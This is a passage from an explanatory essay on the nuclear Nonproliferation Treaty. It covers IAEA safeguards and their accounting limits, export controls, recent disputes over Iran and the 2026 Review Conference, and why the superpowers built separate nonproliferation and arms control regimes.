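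The other members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was lawful. A fact sheet, *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), counts 188 parties and notes that this excludes North Korea. The count of 191 in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes it. Treating North Korea as a member lets other governments say it is still breaking its promises, although this has had no visible effect on North Korea.

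### How safeguards work

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the plants that handle it. Each plant's operator records what comes in and goes out, and periodically measures all the material on site. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the IAEA cannot explain a discrepancy, its board can report the country to the Security Council.

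The official aim of safeguards is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in time, and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection (IAEA model agreement, quoted in Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state might be able to make one bomb from, allowing for losses in processing. What counts as "in time" depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The values below come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary and Cochran's paper.

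| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either material inside used fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
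| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran objects that the one-month goal for separated plutonium makes little sense, because a state could finish the plutonium parts of a bomb sooner and diplomats would need longer to stop it. The IAEA's staff could hardly write their report to the board in a month. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about an eighth of their present size. However, the times in the table assume that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb, so a less prepared state would take longer.

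The measurements themselves are a bigger problem at a few very large plants. Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for over a year:

missing = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg, so its books show 600 kg. If the yearly count finds only 520 kg, 80 kg is missing, which is ten significant quantities. But the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent at plants of this kind, which is 80 kg on an intake of 8,000 kg. The shortfall could therefore be theft or ordinary measurement error.

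How much would someone have to steal before the accounts showed it? Assume that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and that inspectors want no more than one false alarm in twenty years of honest operation. They would then sound the alarm only when more than 132 kg was missing (1.645 × 80). A thief who took exactly 132 kg would still escape half the time, because the errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95 percent sure of catching the theft, the inspectors would need it to be another 132 kg larger:

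detectable loss = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. Someone who took only one would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than an honest operator would. Monthly counts would help, but the same formula still gives about 22 kg. The operator also has to stop work and clear out the equipment for each count.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation in 1990 for the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho, and got 246 kg for a slightly smaller flow of plutonium. Lyman (2005) revisited the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that it still held. SRS Watch (2023) reported that Rokkasho was 25 years behind schedule and still unfinished.

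Smaller plants have already had such shortfalls. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed it was powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material. That was probably right, but the instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator refused until an outside group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by late 1996 had brought the missing amount below 10 kg.

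In Britain, a broken pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of trouble appeared in the plant's material accounts only after about eight months, as Lyman also describes. Nobody had stolen anything in either case, but both discrepancies lasted far longer than the one month in which the IAEA hopes to detect a diversion.

The Japanese government replies that inspectors use seals and cameras as well as accounts. *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, records this reply and adds that shortfalls too small to matter in one year can accumulate over several. The government has a point, because a thief has to carry the plutonium past the cameras as well as hide the gap in the books. The weakness is also confined to plants that handle material in bulk, as powder or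 liquid. At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors count fuel assemblies, and none should be missing.

### What Iraq hid

Accounting for declared material does not detect material that a government never declares. Iraq was an NPT member, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War special UN teams found that it had also run a secret nuclear weapons programme. The regular inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct and had little power to find out whether they were complete.

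In 1993 the IAEA began reviewing how to address this, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of parts such as centrifuge components. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, such as dust wipes that may carry traces of enriched uranium. If they find no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity anywhere in the country, the IAEA can conclude that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency may then inspect some plants less often.

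About 140 states have accepted the Additional Protocol, but it is voluntary. Even where it applies, a small enrichment plant is hard to find. Cochran cites Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to produce one significant quantity a year would cover about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, and use less than 100 kilowatts. Such a plant leaks almost nothing into the air. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every hidden site.

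### Controls on what exporters sell

A hidden plant still needs equipment, and few countries can make all of it. The export rule in Article III covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making bomb material, but the article doesn't list the items. In 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list. The Zangger Committee published it in 1974. It is called the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

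India's nuclear test the same year exposed gaps in the committee's controls. India used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty. France, a major exporter, had joined neither the treaty nor the Zangger Committee. The main suppliers, this time including France, therefore began separate talks in London, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They adopted their own trigger list and agreed to be especially careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

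Iraq exposed another gap, because it had bought much of its equipment as ordinary industrial goods. In 1992 the suppliers added a list of dual-use items, which have both nuclear and other uses, such as precision machine tools and certain high-strength metals. They also agreed not to sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it had safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just the imported item. The group now has 48 members. Each government enforces the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws, and changes need every member's consent.

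The suppliers set aside that condition for India in September 2008, at the urging of the United States. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on tests. In return it could buy reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. Supporters said inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. But countries that had given up the bomb partly for access to nuclear trade now saw India gain that access while keeping its weapons.

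The effect on inspections is limited in any case. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA applies safeguards only to particular items. For 2024, the agency could conclude only that those items had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states also allow inspections at selected facilities, but they may withdraw material from safeguards.

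Governments have evaded the controls through espionage, black-market suppliers such as the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan's network, and centrifuges that made enrichment cheaper.

In April 2004, soon after the exposure of Khan's network, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which concerns non-state actors such as terrorist groups and smugglers rather than the governments that the NPT restrains. It requires every state to outlaw these actors' efforts to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to keep dangerous materials secure, and to control its exports and borders. The Council made it binding on all UN members, including those that never joined the NPT. The resolution has no inspectors, and a government with weak customs services may pass the required laws without stopping much smuggling.

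### Guarantees, sanctions and force

Safeguards and export rules make a bomb slower and riskier to build, but they don't remove the reasons for wanting one. The superpowers addressed those reasons through their alliances. As Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, the United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Neighbours have also reassured each other directly. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

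States that went ahead anyway faced sanctions, which the UN imposed on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and occasionally bombing. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Iraq began a large secret enrichment effort after the 1981 strike, whereas Syria is not known to have tried again.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the hardest current case for the nonproliferation track. It is an NPT member and has enriched uranium far beyond what power reactors need. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined.

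The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. After it, inspectors no longer knew what Iran had. The IAEA's last estimate before the attacks included about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing some 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not said where the material is.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November in which the IAEA admits it does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

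A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In June, inspections became a key part of an interim deal between Washington and Tehran. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they could come only after a final agreement (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). In October, Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

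Little had changed by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster.

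In September, Iranian members of parliament submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports. They could easily make a case under Article X, because the bombing of a member's nuclear sites is plainly an "extraordinary" event.

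The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, probably by a good deal. But inspectors had measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium before the strikes, and now nobody outside Iran can locate it. Whether the strikes helped on balance depends on how much of that uranium survived in usable form and whether Iran still has working centrifuges, and outsiders know neither. Other governments could draw opposite lessons. Iran had broken its safeguards agreement and suffered heavily, which may deter others from doing the same. But Iran had also let inspectors into the plants that were later bombed, while North Korea expelled its inspectors, built weapons and has not been attacked.

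### Has it worked?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons. Kennedy was relying on a secret study by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight built a bomb, and South Africa later gave its weapons up. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built weapons. After India's test the CIA named ten more countries with the means and the motive to build a bomb, and most of them never did.

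The failed forecast of widespread proliferation is weak evidence that the NPT succeeded. Robichaud notes that analysts at the time tended to assume that any country able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. The analysts' assumption may have been wrong, in which case many states would have abstained without a treaty.

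Comparing NPT members with non-members does not settle whether the treaty prevents proliferation, because states that did not want nuclear weapons gave up the least by joining. Suppose that 10 of 100 states want nuclear weapons and will pursue them whether or not they join. If 88 of the other 90 states join, along with 4 of the 10, then 4 of the 92 members (about 4 percent) pursue nuclear weapons, compared with 6 of the 8 non-members (75 percent). The treaty would look very effective even though it had not changed any state's behaviour.

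The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join and accounting for that when they compared members with non-members. Even then, states that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The estimates may miss a leader's private interest in a bomb, which may leave few traces in the data. But the objection also fits some cases badly, since Sweden and Australia had seriously considered nuclear weapons before they joined and stayed without them. Iraq and Libya joined and cheated, so membership was no guarantee, but their cheating does not show that it made no difference.

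Sanctions have seldom stopped a nuclear programme already under way, but Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of them has deterred states from starting one. Miller combined statistics on nuclear programmes since 1950 with a new dataset on American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. After Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection mostly stopped starting programmes. The states that still went ahead, and so ended up under sanctions, were isolated regimes with little to lose. Judging sanctions only by the cases where they were imposed therefore misses the countries that the threat deterred.

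This argument is persuasive as applied to American allies, but much less so for states like North Korea. It also makes the effect of the NPT harder to isolate, because the treaty, the export rules and American pressure all tightened in the same decade. Together they probably kept several countries below the threshold, but nobody can say with much confidence how many, or which measure mattered most.

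### The 2026 Review Conference

The members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they can adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 did not adopt one. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed, and that the last success was in 2010. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied.

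This time the main obstacle was a clause stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping a passage that faulted Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Article II already forbids Iran to make or acquire nuclear weapons for as long as it is a member, so the clause mainly added "never" and singled out one country.

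The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the draft to the delegates and forced someone to object openly. He decided against it, and said afterwards that nobody had blocked consensus because none existed. The American delegate nevertheless blamed Iran for holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate accused two nuclear-armed states of attacking his country and misusing the conference to justify the attacks.

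Even without the quarrel over Iran, the agreement would have had little substance. To the dismay of Japan and South Korea, Viet had already cut a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

According to the United Nations account, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the members' legal obligations remain in force. Inspectors and customs officers do not need a conference document to do their work. Elbahtimy finds this argument too comforting, because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to keep supporting it. No state left the treaty over the failures of 2015 and 2022, which suggests that the damage is slow. An Iranian withdrawal would be much more serious and could come well before the next review conference, set for 2031.

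## Why the superpowers built two regimes instead of one

American and Soviet diplomats finished the NPT in 1968 and began negotiating limits on their own missiles the following year. A single agreement had not entirely dropped out of sight. As late as 1962, both governments presented plans for every state to disarm completely, though neither expected the other to accept. Four conditions explain why the rules that survived came in two sets:

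- Leaders past denial: nobody can take an arsenal away from a state that already has one, so any limit needs its consent.
- A shared interest in exclusion: rivals can agree to keep others out while they go on competing with each other.
- Different verification needs: checking a rival's arsenal exposes military secrets, whereas a third party can check abstention mostly at civilian plants.
- A scarce input: a first bomb requires material that is hard to make and hard to hide, and few suppliers sell the means of making it.

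### From the Irish Resolution to SALT

The idea behind the NPT came from Ireland, which began promoting it at the UN in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that asked the nuclear powers not to hand over control of their weapons or share the information needed to make them, and asked all other states not to make or acquire any. Washington and Moscow both supported it, but for the next five years they disagreed about what counted as handing over control.

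Their dispute was mainly about West Germany. Under a plan called the Multilateral Force, the United States wanted its NATO allies to own and crew a fleet of missile ships together, with an American veto over firing the missiles. American officials hoped that a share in the fleet would satisfy any West German interest in nuclear weapons. Soviet officials saw the plan as a step towards a West German bomb and refused any treaty that left room for the fleet.

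China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Within weeks President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to reconsider American policy. Gilpatric noted at its first meeting that some officials thought the spread of nuclear weapons might be inevitable. According to the political scientist Andrew Coe, the committee's report of January 1965 concluded that the United States could stop the spread, but only with Soviet help (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019, a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*). The Soviet Union would not help enforce a policy that let only America's friends have the bomb.

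Johnson let the Multilateral Force lapse, and in late 1966 the American and Soviet governments agreed on the wording of Article I of the Nonproliferation Treaty. The article bans the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them, which ruled out a jointly owned fleet. It does not mention the American weapons already stationed in allied countries under American control, and the Soviet negotiators did not insist on including them. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

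On the same day, Johnson announced that the superpowers would also hold talks on limiting their own missiles and missile defences. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed these talks, known as SALT, until November 1969. Johnson had proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers in January 1964, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted the superpowers, but they could still test underground and build as many weapons as they liked. They therefore agreed to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons before they agreed to cap any of their own.

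This sequence is not evidence of a master plan. Miller, in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), points out that the superpowers' technical lead was greatest in the 1950s, when they were still spreading nuclear technology to their clients. They tightened the rules only after shocks such as the Chinese and Indian tests, by which time the lead was shrinking. The four conditions can explain why two separate regimes were workable, but they are much less help in explaining when governments would build them.

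### What nobody could take from China

In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. By September 1964 a Chinese test was clearly approaching, and President Johnson and his advisers decided against attacking alone but agreed to ask Moscow about joint action. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted, and three weeks later China tested one.

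At that point, it was still physically possible to stop China from getting the bomb. China had only a few nuclear plants, and American satellites had photographed some of them. But American officials did not want to attack alone, and Soviet leaders did not want to help the United States bomb a communist country. After China's test, American officials gradually stopped considering an attack, and the NPT's cut-off date made China a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

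Five years later, in August 1969, the positions were reversed. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet embassy official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then. The Americans did not encourage the idea, and the Soviet Union never attacked. Since the two superpowers were unwilling to disarm a country with a small, new arsenal by force, neither was going to try it on the other.

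Some states have nevertheless given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its own, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. All four agreed, which fits the claim that limits on existing arsenals need consent and shows that states sometimes consent to give up every weapon. But the United States and the Soviet Union each had a rival to deter and full control of their arsenals, whereas South Africa no longer faced the threats that had led it to build the bomb, and Moscow still held the launch codes for the weapons in the other three countries.

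A government that is free to refuse a limit will accept it only if it expects to gain something. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, sorts these gains into disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined several of these aims in the ABM Treaty. Each pair of rivals therefore has to strike its own bargain, with terms that depend on what each side has and fears. Such terms would make little sense for a hundred countries with no arsenals to trade.

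### Why rivals agreed to keep others out

For a while, both superpowers helped their allies acquire nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theory model to explain why they stopped. An ally's bomb strengthens the whole alliance, but it also makes the ally less dependent on its patron and harder to control.

Some invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose an ally's bomb is worth 2 points to its patron and sets the rival superpower back 2, while the patron also loses 1 point of influence over the ally. If only one superpower lets an ally arm, that superpower gains 1 and its rival loses 2. The rival then lets one of its own allies arm, and each superpower ends up with 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. Both would have been better off at zero, but a superpower that held back alone would have ended up at −2, so they needed an understanding that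 covered both sides' allies.

France and China had already shown the United States and the Soviet Union that they could lose influence over allies that sought their own nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China broke with the Soviet Union while building its own bomb.

Coe and Vaynman call this understanding collusion because the superpowers reached it privately and at the expense of other states. Forcing dozens of determined governments to abstain would have been too great a burden. Most governments, however, preferred that neither they nor their neighbours have the bomb, so the superpowers had to coerce only a few. Enforcement also reassured the others that their neighbours would not arm.

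Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, finds that the United States had the same interest. It tried to slow, halt or reverse the nuclear programmes of its friends as well as its enemies. Gavin attributes this chiefly to self-interest, since each new nuclear state could attack the United States and further limited what it could do.

Historians disagree about what changed the superpowers' minds in the 1960s. Miller emphasises fear of a domino effect, in which one country's bomb makes others want their own, and argues that China's test made American officials take this risk much more seriously. Coe doubts the domino effect was so large, because the United States managed to stop most other countries from getting the bomb even after six had it. Kennedy had also begun discouraging allies from acquiring nuclear weapons in 1961, three years before China's test.

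The historian Leopoldo Nuti offers another explanation in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). As Soviet missiles became able to reach the United States, sharing nuclear weapons with allies became much riskier for Washington, and both superpowers wanted to settle matters in Europe. For Moscow, that mainly meant keeping the bomb from West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension.

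The evidence about West Germany is strong, and it makes Nuti's account of Soviet motives more convincing than one based mainly on trouble with China. It also suggests that arms control and nonproliferation had a common cause. If vulnerability to each other's missiles pushed the superpowers towards the NPT, it also pushed them towards SALT. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, likewise argue that the NPT became possible only once both sides were vulnerable. But this shared cause did not require a single treaty, because the superpowers wanted other states to have no nuclear weapons and intended to keep thousands themselves.

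### Israel, India and the limits of collusion

Israel had secretly built a bomb by 1967. The United States sold Israel F-4 fighter jets without requiring it to sign the NPT. In September 1969, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unpublished understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons and that the United States would stop pressing it to join the treaty.

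According to the collusion model, Moscow should have responded to Israel's bomb by letting one of its own allies arm. Kennedy had worried that Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with a bomb, but Egypt never got one. Secrecy may be the reason, because an undeclared Israeli bomb put less public pressure on Arab governments and Moscow to respond. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, describes a range of positions between having no weapons and having a full deterrent, including "opacity", which means having a bomb without admitting it.

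Rabinowitz and Miller, whose research Maddux and Macdonald discuss, see the understanding with Meir as a second-best form of nonproliferation. Nuti thinks Washington had higher priorities. The two readings are hard to separate because keeping the bomb hidden served both nonproliferation and those other priorities.

The Soviet Union was similarly lenient towards India. In 1967 and 1968, Indian criticism of the NPT annoyed Moscow because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time of India's 1974 test, West Germany had signed and India was a useful counterweight to China, and the Soviet Union did not criticise the test. Each superpower thus enforced nonproliferation most firmly where a new bomb would threaten its own security, and relaxed the rule for partners it did not want to lose.

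The shared interest may be weaker today. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective. Petrovics (2026) writes that nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has collapsed, although it remains in the interest of all three.

### What inspectors see besides weapons

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom limit their arms because inspections can expose military weaknesses. Fear of secret cheating alone does not explain the rarity, since a government can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But a visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by using what it learned than by keeping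 the bargain.

How much openness is enough depends on the temptation to cheat. Suppose a secret programme costs 5 units, has a 20 percent chance of success, and would bring a gain of 100 if it worked. Its expected profit is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. Suppose also that a state which complies receives a reward of 30. It loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone then finds out, or if the programme fails but monitors detect it. If they detect it with probability *p*, the expected loss is:

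30 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*)

If the weapon would bring a gain of 100, cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection, *p*, reaches about 0.38. If the gain is 150, *p* has to be about 0.79. Satellites that detect half of all attempts are therefore enough in the first case but not in the second. Inspectors could raise *p* to 0.79, but if raising it above 0.6 would expose too many secrets, no agreement is possible in the second case, even though both sides would benefit from one.

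As early as 1951, the CIA observed in a report that stricter inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

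As Coe and Vaynman point out, a ban needs closer monitoring than a ceiling. But governments can accept the inspections more easily because they take place at reactors and enrichment plants, which are few, large, slow to produce material and in many cases civilian. If states could make bomb material freely and the rules banned only assembling it into weapons, inspectors would need access to many military bases, where a test of bomb parts can look like an ordinary explosives test.

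Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend this reasoning to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

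| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits possible if inspections are restricted |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: close inspection needed, but usually tolerable | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

A third party such as the IAEA can reduce the exposure further if it reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if all sides trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to trust the special UN inspectors who worked there after the 1991 war. Coe and Vaynman describe how the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter Saddam's palaces and question the security office that both protected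 him and had hidden the weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing these inspections, and American officials took this as evidence that it was still hiding something.

Inspecting civilian sites to check that a country is not building nuclear weapons therefore works much better with governments that do not expect inspections to help their enemies. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reflected the same difficulty, providing for close monitoring at reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

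Verification does not fully explain the superpowers' choices either. In 1964 the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have locked in its lead, however good the satellites were. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing to bargain before the details of enforcement matter. Domestic politics may affect that willingness. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

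### Few suppliers, but not united ones

Export controls could do little to limit the superpowers, which mined or bought their own uranium and had already built the plants they needed. But in the 1960s only a handful of countries could enrich uranium on a large scale or sell a reactor, so their decisions affected almost every newcomer. This gave nonproliferation a means of enforcement that arms control lacked.

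China's test showed that a country did not need to be rich or highly industrialised to build a bomb. But access to scarce expertise still mattered, because China had begun its enrichment programme with Soviet help before Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960.

Gas centrifuges threatened the suppliers' position almost as soon as the NPT was ready. British officials feared that the machines would let a technically weak country enrich uranium secretly "in a garage or cellar", and considered whether the treaty would need revising. Washington preferred to keep the technology secret. Yet Britain later developed centrifuges with the Netherlands and West Germany, partly for profit and partly to make it harder for the West Germans to divert uranium to weapons. The United States supported the project, hoping it would make West Germany more likely to sign the NPT.

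The suppliers also competed for customers. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil sensitive nuclear technology, largely for commercial reasons, and later resisted American pressure to cancel the deal. France had offered similar sales before Washington persuaded it to stop. Gavin and colleagues cite both cases as evidence against the view that exporters act mainly for strategic reasons. Control was possible because there were few suppliers, but each still had to decide that keeping another country from getting the bomb was worth losing a sale.

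### India's objection and the 2017 ban

India objected to the unequal rules while governments were still negotiating them. In 1965, India and seven other non-aligned countries sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons. India wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons too, but the NPT only required them to negotiate.

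India also had a practical reason to refuse. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and the treaty would let China keep its nuclear weapons while forbidding India to build its own. India abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 and has never joined. Indian officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

The charge is a strong one. Nobody could have taken the superpowers' arsenals by force, but the superpowers could have agreed to stop producing material for more bombs, as they had asked others to do, and they chose not to. They also offered little in return. According to Gavin and colleagues, the historian Dane Swango found that the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear help largely continued what the United States was already doing. Gavin doubts that either superpower took its promises of assistance and disarmament very seriously. At the first review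 conference, in 1975, members without nuclear weapons were already complaining about the lack of progress on disarmament.

Most governments joined the NPT anyway. The superpowers pressured some of them, but many did not want a bomb and gained from a neighbour's promise not to build one. An unequal treaty can still make its weaker members safer, though that does not make the inequality fair or oblige anyone to accept it indefinitely.

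In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans all its members alike from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its arsenal or by agreeing to a schedule for destroying it, which members have limited to ten years with a possible extension. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

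None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the prohibition treaty or has joined it, including India, despite its old demand for equal obligations. No NATO member has joined either. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes an NPT meeting in Geneva where American and Russian delegates quarrelled over almost everything but seemed to share a "visceral dislike" of the treaty.

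Supporters of the ban do not expect nuclear-armed states to sign soon. They hope it will work like the treaty against landmines, which influenced some governments that never joined, and they argue that nuclear weapons will be easier to abolish if the law stops treating them as acceptable for five countries. They may be proved right over several decades. So far the ban has bound only states without nuclear weapons, nearly all of which had already promised in the NPT not to acquire any, and no nuclear-armed state has dismantled a warhead to comply with it.

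## Whether each regime depends on the other

Non-nuclear states have complained since the 1960s that they gave up the bomb while the nuclear powers kept theirs. If this complaint changes how they behave, limits on the largest arsenals also help to stop the bomb from spreading. Arms control could also depend on nonproliferation, because two rivals can accept ceilings more easily when few other states have nuclear weapons.

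### Article VI and the pledges that followed

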